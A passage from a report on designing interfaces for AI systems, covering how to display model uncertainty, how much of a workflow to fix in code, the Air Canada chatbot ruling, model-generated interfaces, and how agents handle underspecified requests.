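Participants flagged more claims with the summary, but a smaller share were false alarms (13 of 104, compared with 5 of 23 with a single description, excluding matters of opinion), so they had not simply become suspicious of everything. Nine descriptions contain more mistakes than one, which probably explains part of the increase in flagged claims. The researchers also chose difficult images likely to produce disagreement, so the benefit may be smaller in ordinary use.

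### Contradictions, explanations and sources

A single answer can also contradict itself, as some of GPT-4's answers about Keira did. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied this in a preregistered experiment, with the analysis fixed in advance. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, with answers from a fictitious model called Theta that was wrong half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

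Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

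The contradictions helped, but most people still accepted the wrong answer. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, which arose in only three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference. Participants also saw only one answer to each question, so the result doesn't show how they would react to several conflicting answers.

Sources were more useful than explanations. Adding links to answers without explanations raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%, yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. The links were real and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every AI product.

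*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of 46 physicians, suggests that a citation can make a wrong answer more convincing. When physicians had been right on their own, they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time if they thought a cited source supported it, compared with 92% otherwise. When they had been wrong on their own, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% otherwise. The physicians themselves rated the sources, so these figures can't show how much the citations changed their minds.

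### Probabilities, labels and hedges

Token probability is the easiest signal of doubt to obtain, because the model computes it anyway, but it depends on wording as well as meaning. A participant in the *RELIC* study (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that a low probability may only reflect a choice between "footballer" and "football player". If a model has a 90% chance of naming the right profession, split equally between those two terms, each term gets 45%. Whichever one appears on the screen then looks doubtful, even though the model's outputs rarely differ on the profession.

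RELIC, which Cheng and colleagues built, compares the meanings of several answers from a language model. It breaks the main answer into separate claims and uses another language model to work out how many of the additional answers support or contradict each claim. Users can click on a doubtful detail to see the alternatives and the sentences they came from. Ten people used RELIC to correct a short biography of Don Featherstone, who created the pink plastic flamingo. The answers disagreed about the town where he was born but placed it in Massachusetts, so some participants replaced the town with the state.

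Participants interpreted the counts differently. When most of the other answers didn't mention a claim but none contradicted it, one participant thought the claim should be removed, while another would keep it if it was a minor detail. The study did not compare RELIC with another interface, so it can't show whether the system made anyone more accurate.

Words such as "possibly" are easier to read than counts, but models use them poorly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies in which models tended to sound decisive and chose hedging words inconsistently. In one study, models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Hedges are more informative when software bases them on something it has measured. For example, the prototype by Chen and colleagues can describe a detail that appears in 56% of the image descriptions as "moderately supported".

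*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of marking doubt in long answers. Eighteen participants had to choose five things to check in each answer. One interface labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, U-Lens, listed specific doubts in order of priority and explained each one, for example that the answer might have confused two locations. With U-Lens, participants spent an average of 0.13 of their five checks on passages that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in 22 minutes instead of 29. Their judgments were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that could be due to chance.

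One participant explained the problem with a bare label: "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?" But showing specific doubts led some people to read the unmarked text less carefully. Another participant said there was "no way" they would verify a sentence that U-Lens had not marked.

An AI can express too much or too little confidence. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), about 74% of participants who had help in judging an overconfident AI recognized the problem, significantly more than without help, and their trust fell. But the same kind of help also lowered trust in an underconfident AI, whose predictions deserved more trust than its stated confidence implied. People may take any warning about confidence as a reason to trust the system less. None of these experiments compared a number, a highlight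 and a hedge as ways to express the same doubt, so they don't show which form works best.

### Who does the judging

One objection to these displays is that they make the user do the work of comparing ten answers or resolving a list of doubts after asking a single question. Weisz and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that when a system produces several outputs, the user still has to find the satisfactory one. One person whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed could not compare more than three. Workload ratings did not rise significantly in the study by Swoopes and colleagues, but the researchers suspected that participants might not have read all ten answers thoroughly. Someone who skims ten similar answers may feel reassured without having checked any of them.

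The objection is weak when people are choosing something they like, since nobody else can do that for them. When they are checking facts, software can do much of the comparison. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 11 of the 15 participants liked the summary of agreements and disagreements best. Programmers can go further by having software test several versions of a program and show them only those that pass. U-Lens saved people from having to decide what to check, but some then felt they had to check whether it had missed anything.

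Users still need to judge an answer when they see only one, but it's easier for them to skip that step. All ten people who tried RELIC said they would never ask an ordinary chatbot the same question several times to compare its answers. A sensible compromise is for software to generate several answers, show one, and alert the user when the others differ on a point that would affect what the user does next.

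Comparing answers would still miss any mistake they all share, such as the aquarium agent choosing a resident fare on every run. The comparison also has to happen before an agent acts, because it can't buy the tickets ten times to see whether the purchases match.

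## How much of the interface should stay fixed

An ordinary ticket page would have helped the aquarium teacher more than a comparison of ten answers. But designers have to create that page in advance, and it can offer only the tickets they thought of. A company that adds AI to a product has to decide which parts of the interface to keep fixed and which to leave to the model. The main options run roughly from the most fixed to the least.

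| Design | What the user can rely on | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional form or workflow | The same fields and steps every time | Help with requests nobody planned for |
| Fixed sequence with a model at some steps | The order of the steps and the permitted branches | Easy backtracking, and certainty about what each model step will produce |
| Written instructions with coded rules | The coded rules, while those instructions are in force | A predictable route through the conversation |
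| Chat that fills in ready-made widgets | The way each widget works | Knowing which widget will appear |
| Plain chat | The text box and the history of messages | Any structure for asking, comparing or checking |
| Screen composed by a model | The screen's behaviour until the model replaces it | Knowing where things will be next time |

A screen can look fixed without behaving predictably. In plain chat, for example, the window hardly changes, but almost everything that appears in it does.

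### The case against the bare chat window

Saarinen runs Linear, which makes software for planning and tracking work. In his 2026 essay, he argues that the "slippery" feeling of AI products "almost always" comes from the interface rather than the language model, which makes it a problem for designers to solve. He mainly criticizes the chat window. He thinks it suited the first AI tools because nobody knew what they could do and a conversation lets people ask for anything. In regular work, though, the answers pile up in a stream of text that is hard to compare or connect to anything else. Two colleagues who want the same thing can get very different results because they worded it differently, and the blank box doesn't guide either of them. He accepts chat for exploration but not for serious, repeated work in a team.

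Linear instead places agents inside the structure its users already know. Its *Agent Interaction Guidelines (AIG)* contains six rules. First, an agent should disclose that it is an agent. Linear's own product shows this with a badge beside the agent's name. Second, the agent should work through the product's existing controls, so that when it changes a task's status, the change appears in the activity feed just as a person's would. Third, it should respond at once when someone calls on it. Linear's *Interaction Best Practices* gives developers a 10-second limit, after which the product shows the agent as unresponsive.

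The fourth rule is that an agent should show whether it is thinking, waiting, working or finished, and let people inspect its reasoning and tool calls. The fifth is that it should stop when told to and not resume until it gets a clear signal. The last rule is that an agent cannot be held accountable, so responsibility has to stay with a person. *Our approach to building the Agent Interaction SDK* explains how Linear built this rule into its product. Users can assign a task only to a human and delegate it only to an agent, so every delegated task still has a person assigned to it.

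Saarinen would rather give the agent good plans, documents and constraints before it starts than have a person approve every step. He thinks step-by-step approval would slow the work down, and people would end up rubber-stamping it.

### Failures that no layout can prevent

Saarinen's claim is most convincing where the interface gives people no chance to step in. The introduction to his essay describes an agent that emails a customer before the user has reviewed the message. A screen that held the draft until someone pressed "Send" would have prevented this without any change to the model.

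Better interfaces might also lead people to give clearer instructions. But even when Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues told GPT-5 exactly what would count as success, it failed at least once in three runs on 42% of desktop tasks, which is hard to reconcile with "almost always".

Other failures are unrelated to instructions. If a model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time, as GPT-4.1 did on many graduate-level questions, a layout can't correct it. An interface can limit the damage by delaying an action or showing a source, but the correct information has to come from somewhere else. Linear's six rules make it easier to see who did what and to stop an agent, but they don't make its work correct. Saarinen also offers no measurements, and his company sells the kind of structured product he recommends.

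### OpenAI's canvas and Intercom's document

In the same week of October 2025, two companies announced tools for building agents that combine fixed steps with a model's judgment. OpenAI's tool, Agent Builder, let developers connect boxes with lines on a canvas. *Introducing AgentKit* (OpenAI, 2025) shows a customer service example in which one agent classifies the request and an if/else box sends it to a specialist agent, such as one for returns. Developers could also add boxes that checked for attempts to manipulate the model, checked for invented statements, or paused for a user's approval.

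Intercom, which makes customer service software, announced Procedures for its agent, Fin. A Procedure looks like a document. Intercom's customer writes instructions for Fin in ordinary English and inserts fixed elements where it wants them, such as conditions, requests for data from other systems, or code.

Fin's *A tale of two Agent Builders* compares the two products and favours Procedures. The Intercom designer who wrote it admits to having a stake in the comparison. The designer argues that a canvas belongs to an older kind of software, in which somebody maps every path in advance. Real customers double back and change the subject, and a canvas that covers every detour becomes tangled. With a document, the model can handle small variations by itself, and a company can start by pasting in the instructions it already gives its staff. The designer concedes that a canvas may look more approachable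 at first, and that OpenAI was building for a much wider range of uses.

The contrast is less sharp than the designer suggests. In OpenAI's example, a model classified each request, so the same message could go down different branches on different days even though the branches were fixed. A Procedure has the same weakness at the point where it starts. According to Intercom's *Building Fin Procedures*, Fin compares every customer message with a written description of when the Procedure applies, and starts the Procedure when it is confident that they match. If the company allows it, Fin can also switch to another Procedure partway through. A coded rule therefore protects the company only while its Procedure is running.

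OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it would close Agent Builder, and shut it down on 30 November. In *Migrate from Agent Builder*, OpenAI offers customers two replacements, a toolkit for building agents in code and "workspace agents" that people set up in ChatGPT by describing what they want. It warns that workflows "with strong determinism at their core" may not carry over faithfully to workspace agents. OpenAI's notices give no reason for the closure, so it does not prove the Intercom designer right. But teams that used the canvas to fix the order of steps without programming now have to write code or accept looser control.

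Procedures is still on sale, and much of it is now fixed. A company can reuse one identity check at several points in a Procedure, make Fin wait for an employee to approve a refund, and write closing messages that Fin sends word for word in the company's default language. Fin's *Simulations for Procedures* (2026) describes an added way to test a Procedure before real customers use it, through practice conversations with an AI customer and made-up data.

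### A refund handled by a model and by code

A refund shows how the two kinds of control can work together. Suppose a shop refunds orders up to 30 days old and lets its agent pay up to $100 without asking anyone. A customer writes that her kettle leaks and that the box is in the bin. The model works out that she wants her money back rather than a replacement. It finds the kettle among her recent orders, asks which one she means if there are two, and passes the order number to ordinary code.

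The code then makes the checks that must come out the same way every time:

1. It sends a six-digit number to the email address on the account and compares it with what the customer types.
2. It confirms that the order belongs to that account and that nobody has already refunded it.
3. It looks up the order date and rejects anything older than 30 days.
4. It looks up the price and pays if the price is $100 or less. Otherwise it passes the case to an employee.

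The model can word its questions differently in every conversation without affecting these checks. For example, a case involving a $140 kettle goes to an employee no matter how persuasive the customer is.

This works only if the code takes the price and date from the shop's own records. If the model supplied the amount, it could write 90 instead of 900, and the check would approve the payment. The limit also has to apply inside the payment system. Otherwise, the model might call the payment tool in a conversation that never triggered the refund instructions.

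The model can still make mistakes. It might pick the wrong order from the right account, which the shop can catch by showing the customer the item and price before paying. It might also record a change of mind as a fault. If the shop treats changes of mind and faults differently, an employee may have to decide which one applies, because no simple rule can settle it.

Code can be wrong as well. Fin's guide to code conditions recommends Python for critical actions and includes a sample test for whether an order falls within the last 30 days. The test counts only complete days, so an order placed 30 days and 23 hours ago still passes. A shop may not have intended that, but the test applies the same rule to every customer, and a programmer can correct it once for all of them. A model that judged whether an order was "recent enough" might accept one customer's order and reject another's of the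 same age.

### The Air Canada chatbot

Controls on payments do not restrict what a chatbot promises. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the reduction.

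Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chat. It also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

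News of the case spread as a warning about AI, but the decision does not establish whether the chatbot's answer came from a language model or an out-of-date script, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot. Moffatt had no way to tell either. The reply appeared on the airline's own site, gave a precise deadline and named the form to use, so it looked just like a policy. The link to the real policy did not help, unsurprisingly, since most participants in the experiment with the fictitious model Theta never opened a link.

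In a safer design, the model would interpret the question and the software would display the relevant policy passage unchanged. If the model adds a summary, the screen can label it as one. The model might still select the wrong passage, but the customer would at least be reading a rule the airline wrote.

### How a prompt becomes a working page

At the far end of the range, a model generates the screen as well as the words on it. In this report, "generated interface" means anything produced this way, from a small form to a complete application made for one request.

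*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's software builds a complete web page from a user's request. The software combines the request with a set of instructions, which ran to about 3,000 words in an early prototype and includes examples, steps for planning the page and advice on avoiding common errors. The model searches the web for facts and writes the page's code. Where the page needs a picture, the model inserts an address that makes Google's server find or generate one. Small programs then repair common faults, and the user's browser displays the result. When a parent asked it to teach a five-year-old arithmetic through basketball, the software made four games, including one that teaches binary numbers with switches.

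Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, add more planning before the code is generated. Their system first has a model turn the request into a list of requirements, then map the views a user might move between. The system describes each component as a finite state machine, which consists of the states the component can be in, a starting state, the things a user can do to it, and a rule $\delta$ for moving between states. If the component is in state $s$ and the user does $e$, the next state is $\delta(s, e)$. A flash card, for example, has two states, "question showing" and "answer showing". It starts in the first, and each click switches it to the other.

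A model then writes the code, using a library of ready-made parts such as maps and calculators. It produces several versions, scores them against criteria written for that request, and revises the best one. It stops when a version scores at least 90 out of 100 or after five rounds. In 78% of comparisons, people preferred the full system to one that generated the page in a single attempt, so the revision seems worthwhile, although it can take several minutes.

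Both methods produce ordinary program code, so most of the finished page is deterministic. The flash card turns over the same way on every click. The variation returns when the user asks for something else, because the model then writes a new page and may move or rename the controls.

### Preference on first sight

People who compare generated pages with text usually prefer the pages. Leviathan and colleagues took 100 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, removed eight, and showed raters pairs of results for the rest. The raters preferred the generated page to text formatted with headings and bullet points 82.8% of the time, and preferred the text 13.9% of the time.

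Raters preferred pages made by human experts in 50.0% of comparisons and generated pages in 35.3%, with no preference in the rest. The experts were freelance web developers who charged $100 to $130 a page and typically spent three to five hours on each. Given the difference in time and cost, the model's result is impressive. However, Google had prepared the pages in advance, whereas a real user would often have waited a minute or two. The comparison also measured only preference, not whether people understood more or whether the facts on the page were right.

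The same study bears on Saarinen's claim about interfaces and models, because switching to newer models eliminated the errors in its system's outputs. The share of outputs with errors was 60% with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 29% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and zero with the Gemini 2.5 models and Gemini 3. The design around the model also mattered, since raters preferred pages made with the full instructions to those made with a minimal set.

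Chen and colleagues found similar preferences on 100 model-written requests. Raters chose the generated interface over a chat with Claude 3.7 in 84% of cases, and over a chat with GPT-4o in 69%. The lead shrank when 76 people supplied 380 requests like those they normally made. They preferred the generated interface for 50.8% of these and the chat for 41.1%. The second result is probably the better guide to everyday use, where many questions need only a short answer. The system built an interface for every request, whether or not one was needed.

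Raters' preferences also varied by subject. They preferred the generated interface for about 94% of requests on data analysis, but for only half of those on advanced AI, where a plain explanation often worked just as well.

Appearance affected how much people trusted the content. Raters who commented on credibility mostly favoured the generated interfaces and called them more professional, although many thought both answers were reasonable. Chen and colleagues warn that a polished page may make people overconfident in content that could be false. The Air Canada chatbot misled a customer with a few lines of text, and an error in a well-made calculator or chart could be harder to doubt.

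### Learning and repeated use

Preference on first sight doesn't show whether an interface helps people get something done. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. Six reviewers worked through 100 tasks and needed an average of 3.4 exchanges with the agent by text but only 1.2 with generated interfaces. The difference is partly due to how the researchers counted exchanges, since a form with ten fields counted as one however long it took to fill in. They also selected tasks for which the interface worked.

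Other results are less favourable. *Software as Content* (2026) describes an earlier study in which generated forms inside a chat saved time and mental effort but could make people less effective when the options were limited. A form can only collect answers to the questions written into it, even when a model writes them. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) tested generated apps meant to help people change their behaviour. It measured the effect of tailoring an app to a person separately from the effect of letting the person keep revising it, and found that revising could make outcomes worse, even if people enjoy it.

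People become skilled at using an interface through repetition only if the same action keeps having the same effect. *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (2026) reports that participants in several studies struggled to work out how a system whose outputs varied interpreted what they did. They fell back on methods they already knew, such as typing when they could have used pictures. Some spoke to an experimental car assistant as if it followed fixed rules, as older assistants did. A short test of a new interface may therefore reveal more about people's old habits than about the interface.

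*Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) followed three people through six or seven sessions over three to four days. By the second session, they had settled several preferences about how the system should find out what they wanted. Their preference for a rough sketch or a more finished version took longer to settle, and for two of them it was still changing in the fifth or seventh session. Software could probably store the preferences that settle early and ask each time how finished the version should be. But a study of three people over a few days can't show whether anyone becomes fast and confident with screens that keep changing, and none of these studies followed people for months.

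### Keeping the structure when the layout changes

Preserving the way a person has organized information can make changing screens easier to learn. *Maru* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents a chat system that does this with four kinds of rule. In an apartment search, a partition might group the listings by neighbourhood, and a hierarchy might put price and commute under each apartment. An order might put safety before price, and a vocabulary rule might record that "affordable" means less than $1,800 a month. The system infers these rules when the user types a request, sorts a list or drags an item, and applies them to the next screen even if a map has replaced a table.

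Twelve people used Maru for one task and a version without the rules for another. That version still received a log of everything the user had done, so it had about as much information, but less organized. Participants accepted or rejected each new screen.

| System | Screens accepted, first half of session | Screens accepted, second half |
|---|---|---|
| Maru | 74% | 61% |
| Version without rules | 71% | 33% |

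Maru and the version without rules performed almost equally at first because early in a task there was little structure to preserve. Later, people using the version without rules pasted in their old requests with new conditions added, or stopped asking for new screens and kept working in an old one. One participant asked it to add activities to a calendar, and it made a new calendar instead. Participants reached a satisfactory screen after an average of 5.6 attempts with Maru, compared with 7.8 without the rules. They did not feel significantly more in control with Maru, and with only 12 participants, the size of its advantage is uncertain.

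Maru's rules also caused trouble when they stayed in force after the user had moved on to a different task. One participant switched from comparing PhD programmes to looking at research labs and rejected three screens in a row, each arranged by rules about the cost of living. An "off-campus" category from a search for a picnic venue appeared among food suggestions. The average number of rules grew from 15 in the first quarter of a session to 102 in the last, and the two participants with the most rules accepted the fewest screens.

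These results suggest a looser standard of consistency than the old rule that an action should have the same effect everywhere. A list can reasonably become a map if the groups, priorities and definitions stay as the user left them. Kim and colleagues similarly argue that designers should set boundaries on variation instead of trying to eliminate it.

The old rule still makes sense for controls with serious consequences. A button that makes a payment, deletes data or stops an agent should keep its name, place and effect on every screen, and a model should not be able to redraw it. Stable controls also help someone who checks a running task for a few seconds. *Calm Agent* (2026) points out that with a generated interface, this person may have to reopen a workspace, find controls that have moved and wait for the screen to regenerate.

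A consistent appearance is easier to achieve but guarantees less. Google's researchers could keep colours and fonts the same across pages by adding a detailed style to the instructions, and *GUIDE* (2026) lets professional designers set examples for generated screens to follow. But if two pages have identical "Save" buttons, and one stores a draft while the other publishes it, the shared style makes users more likely to publish by mistake. Designers would need to check what the buttons do as well as how they look.

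People also need a way to drop a structure they no longer want. Maru had a panel for this, but participants made only 29 of their 838 rule changes there, and those without design experience rarely opened it. Kim and colleagues propose tying rules to a particular part of the task and letting unused ones fade. But the user may not notice that a rule has gone. When the task seems to have changed, the software could instead offer a one-click choice to keep or drop the grouping by neighbourhood.

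## Choices an agent makes without asking

Software can ask a user whether to keep a grouping that is visible on screen, but many of an agent's choices are never displayed. The aquarium teacher, for example, didn't specify how many of the 50 children lived in the state. Because residents and non-residents have different fares, the children's tickets could come to 51 different totals, one for each possible number of residents from 0 to 50. All 51 are "task-valid" in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' terms, but only one is "user-valid", meaning right for this class.

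An agent that made no mistakes and took the same steps on every run would still have to assume something about where the children live. Repeatability could make that assumption harder to notice. If the agent had quoted different prices on Monday and Tuesday, the teacher might have wondered why.

### What people leave out and how agents respond

People often discover what they should have specified only after seeing an answer. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, which searches for sources and writes a long report with citations. The junior researchers reworded 203 questions after reading an answer. In 176 of these, the final version added information, most often a limit on the scope, such as a period or place.

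Wen and colleagues then removed such details from benchmark questions and gave them to three agents. The answers covered less of what the full questions asked for, but for the two agents that cited sources, the share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly. Someone who checked the sources would have found nothing wrong, just as the teacher found the right price on the aquarium's website. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that details were missing. When they did notice, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on, and those answers tended to lose more quality than answers where the agent showed no sign of noticing. That may be because agents notice only the most serious gaps, so the result doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm.

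Missing restrictions are especially hard for an agent to detect. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built *AM-Bench* from 48 tasks, each with a full version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the restrictions were vague or absent. Across 20,160 runs, they counted a success only if the agent finished the task and followed every restriction in the full version. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full instructions. When the restrictions were absent, agents still finished the task in 77.5% of runs, but each time they broke at least one of the omitted restrictions.

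The agents seldom asked for missing information. In three of the four software setups, they asked in about one run in ten, and in the fourth, about one in four. Huang and colleagues estimated that full answers to those questions would have raised the success rate by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the restrictions were missing. An agent has an obvious reason to ask when it doesn't know what to produce, but it can finish a task without knowing a restriction.

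Designers can bring open choices to the user at three points, each with its own costs.

| Remedy | Interruptions | User's attention | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before acting on a choice | One for each question | Answering, and possibly less checking later | Little, unless a late answer means redoing work |
| Show choices during the run | None that the user must answer | Following and judging the choices as they appear | A second model reading the run |
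| Show alternatives afterwards | None during the run | A longer review | Extra work for every alternative |

### Asking first

Counting questions is a crude way to measure how much they bother people. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) charge one unit for each question, up to one more if it is hard to read, and up to one more if it was not worth asking:

$$A = \sum_q \left[1 + \left(1 - \frac{r_q}{20}\right) + \left(1 - \frac{v_q}{10}\right)\right]$$

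Here $r_q$ is the question's readability out of 20 and $v_q$ is its value out of 10. A language model assigns both scores. A question gets a high value only if the conversation doesn't already contain the answer, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it and the user can supply it. Asking the teacher to confirm the number of children might score 18 for readability and 1 for value, giving a cost of 2. Asking how many of them live in the state might score 18 and 10, giving a cost of 1.1. When two annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, they rated the one with the higher cost more tiring in 75% of their judgments, excluding ties.

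Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on customer service and shopping tasks, with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Agents with no limit asked an average of 2.8 questions per session. A limit of one question reduced the demand on users' attention by 73%, and a limit of three reduced it by 36%. Agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score under these limits, but much of that score did not depend on asking. They kept 49% of the gain from asking when limited to one question and 80% when limited to three. Simply telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on attention by only 16%.

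Models differ greatly in how well they ask questions. On telecom support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Setting the same question limit for every model would therefore make little sense. Asking too little can also be a bigger problem than asking too much. The shopping tasks left seven requirements unstated on average, and agents with no question limit obtained only 31% of them.

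Other work suggests that developers can train agents to recognize when to ask. In 84% of cases, the agent in *CLEAT* (2026) correctly judged whether an instruction needed clarifying. On programming tasks, too many questions can bring in irrelevant or unusable information that offsets whatever the agent learns, according to *Asking What Matters* (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that on complex tasks, its commercial programming agent Claude Code stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. The finding doesn't show how useful the questions are.

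An agent also has to ask early enough for the answer to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld one piece of information from each task and supplied it at a set point in the run. On one set of tool-use tasks, agents that never learned the goal solved 40% of tasks at least once in three attempts. This rose to 78% when they learned the goal a tenth of the way through the run, but only to 50% when they learned it three-tenths of the way through, and by seven-tenths it no longer helped. Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, lost its value more slowly. It raised the figure from 33% to 46% when it came early and to 36% at the halfway point. Some of these groups of tasks were very small, and newer models have replaced the ones tested, but any agent that has built on the wrong goal will still have work to redo.

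The aquarium agent could hardly have asked about residence at the start, because it didn't learn that residence mattered until it opened the price list. The best time to ask was then, before it settled on a total.

Asking can also make people check less. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people each considered an assistant's plans for three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences for each decision. Two of the three plans broke a stated requirement. For example, if a participant chose to install the lock without help, the plan matched that choice but allowed two weeks for delivery when the limit was one week.

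People who had answered questions felt better understood and spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each plan, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted more plans unchanged, both correct ones (76%, compared with 61%) and faulty ones (52%, compared with 39%). The two increases are about equal, so the questions seem to have made people more accepting in general, without making them much better or worse at telling good plans from bad. Those who had answered questions accepted faulty plans more often when the fault lay in a part that a question had covered (60%) than when it lay elsewhere (43%), perhaps because they assumed the assistant had taken care of anything it asked about. The plans also followed people's answers, so the differences between the groups could come from the questions themselves, from plans that fitted better, or from both.

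### Predicting the answer instead

Personalization tries to avoid questions by inferring what a user wants from past behaviour. In interviews for *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), which studied support tailored to a model of the user, participants generally did not find the agent disruptive. But inferences from past behaviour can be wrong. If the teacher had bought resident tickets for family trips every summer, a personalized agent would have had more reason to choose the resident fare for the class. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that a model of the user will always lack some context, and add that collecting more raises privacy concerns.

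Zhang and colleagues gave agents a memory of the user's earlier answers and had them check each new question against it. This cut the demand on the user's attention by a further 13% with little loss of score. A related problem arose on the shopping tasks, where the agents mistook options listed on product pages for preferences the shopper had stated, and so withheld questions they should have asked. Requiring agents to give an evidence-based reason before dropping a question raised the task score by 5.2 points on the three models tested. Remembering what a user has said is therefore safer than inferring what the user would say, provided the software keeps the two apart.

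### Decision cards during the run

An agent can also keep working while the interface shows the choices it is making. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explored this in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, first interviewing 12 people in engineering, design and research who used agents daily. They often had to wait a few minutes for an agent without knowing how long it would take. Ten often watched for mistakes, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder, but they mostly found the trace, the on-screen record of the agent's steps, impossible to follow. Eleven switched to other work and seven turned to their phones or social media, and the interviewees wanted help that they could easily ignore.

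The researchers built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent's own chat that can read the agent's run but can't change its work. Below the chat, it lists decision cards and explore cards. A decision card describes a choice the agent made that the user's prompt had left open, with evidence such as the relevant code. For an app that organizes potluck dinners, it might show the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes per guest. An explore card suggests something to consider next, such as tracking allergies.

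Sixteen people then did two tasks of about 15 minutes each, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short promotional videos and half built small web tools. The median wait was a little over a minute either way. People spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. They also rated their experience from 1 to 7.

| Statement or measure | Median without Sidecar | Median with Sidecar | Statistically significant |
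|---|---|---|---|
| My attention drifted from the task | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| I made more progress while the agent worked | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| I felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5 | Yes |
| I considered alternatives I would not have thought of | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5 | Yes |
| I noticed choices the AI made that I had not asked for | 5 | 6 | No |

The last row matters most for underspecified requests, and its result is inconclusive. With only 16 participants, the survey could easily have missed a real effect. Self-reports are also a poor way to measure noticing, because people don't know which choices they overlooked. The interviews were more encouraging. Six people described discovering an unwanted decision during the run, including one who saw what game the agent was building, realized they wanted a different one and stepped in. Pu and colleagues tested Sidecar as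 a whole, so the study can't show how much the decision cards contributed beyond the chat.

The extra mental demand came from thinking about the suggestions and relating them to the agent's work. Participants opened 45 of the 112 suggestions. Some suggestions addressed the wrong kind of decision. One designer saw cards about an algorithm she had deliberately left to the agent, but she would rather have known where it got the spacing and the font. Another participant was comfortable thinking one step ahead but felt caught in a loop when new suggestions arrived before they had dealt with the last one. Five people cited novelty as a reason for their engagement, so the effect on attention may fade.

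### Alternatives after the run

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose showing, after the agent has finished, what it would have found if it had made different choices. They call this display an Agentic Path Map. They tested the idea on data analysis, where two defensible choices of statistical method can lead to opposite conclusions.

Their 48 participants knew some statistics, and most came from a university. Each considered two questions, whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and what helps capuchin monkeys win fights. The researchers had nine expert-approved analyses of each question, with results ranging from negative to positive. Participants gave an estimate, reviewed results described as AI-generated, and then gave a new estimate with the results out of sight. For one question they saw only the analysis with the highest or lowest result. For the other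 they saw either all nine analyses or the three with the lowest, median and highest results.

The researchers measured overreliance by how far people moved towards an extreme result:

$$\text{Weight of Advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{displayed result} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 7 has a Weight of Advice of 0.7. When people saw several results, the formula used the result they had moved towards. The researchers preregistered seven hypotheses about what would happen when people saw several analyses instead of one.

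| Preregistered hypothesis | Estimated difference | Probability that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Less weight on extreme results | −0.28 | 99.9% |
| Final estimate closer to the median of the nine | 0.95 standard deviations closer | 96% |
| Wider range of plausible values | +0.02 of the scale | 74% |
| Longer review | +138 seconds | Nearly 100% |
| More effort due to the task's complexity | +0.67 on a 9-point scale | 99% |
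| More effort due to the presentation | +0.41 | 95% |
| More productive effort, of the kind involved in learning | +0.18 | 82% |

People relied less on extreme results but took more than two minutes longer. Their certainty barely fell, even though the analyses disagreed about the direction of the effect. Five participants said they had anchored on the median, so for some people the display may have replaced one anchor with a better one. Participants also rarely thought of alternatives without help. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific change to the analysis.

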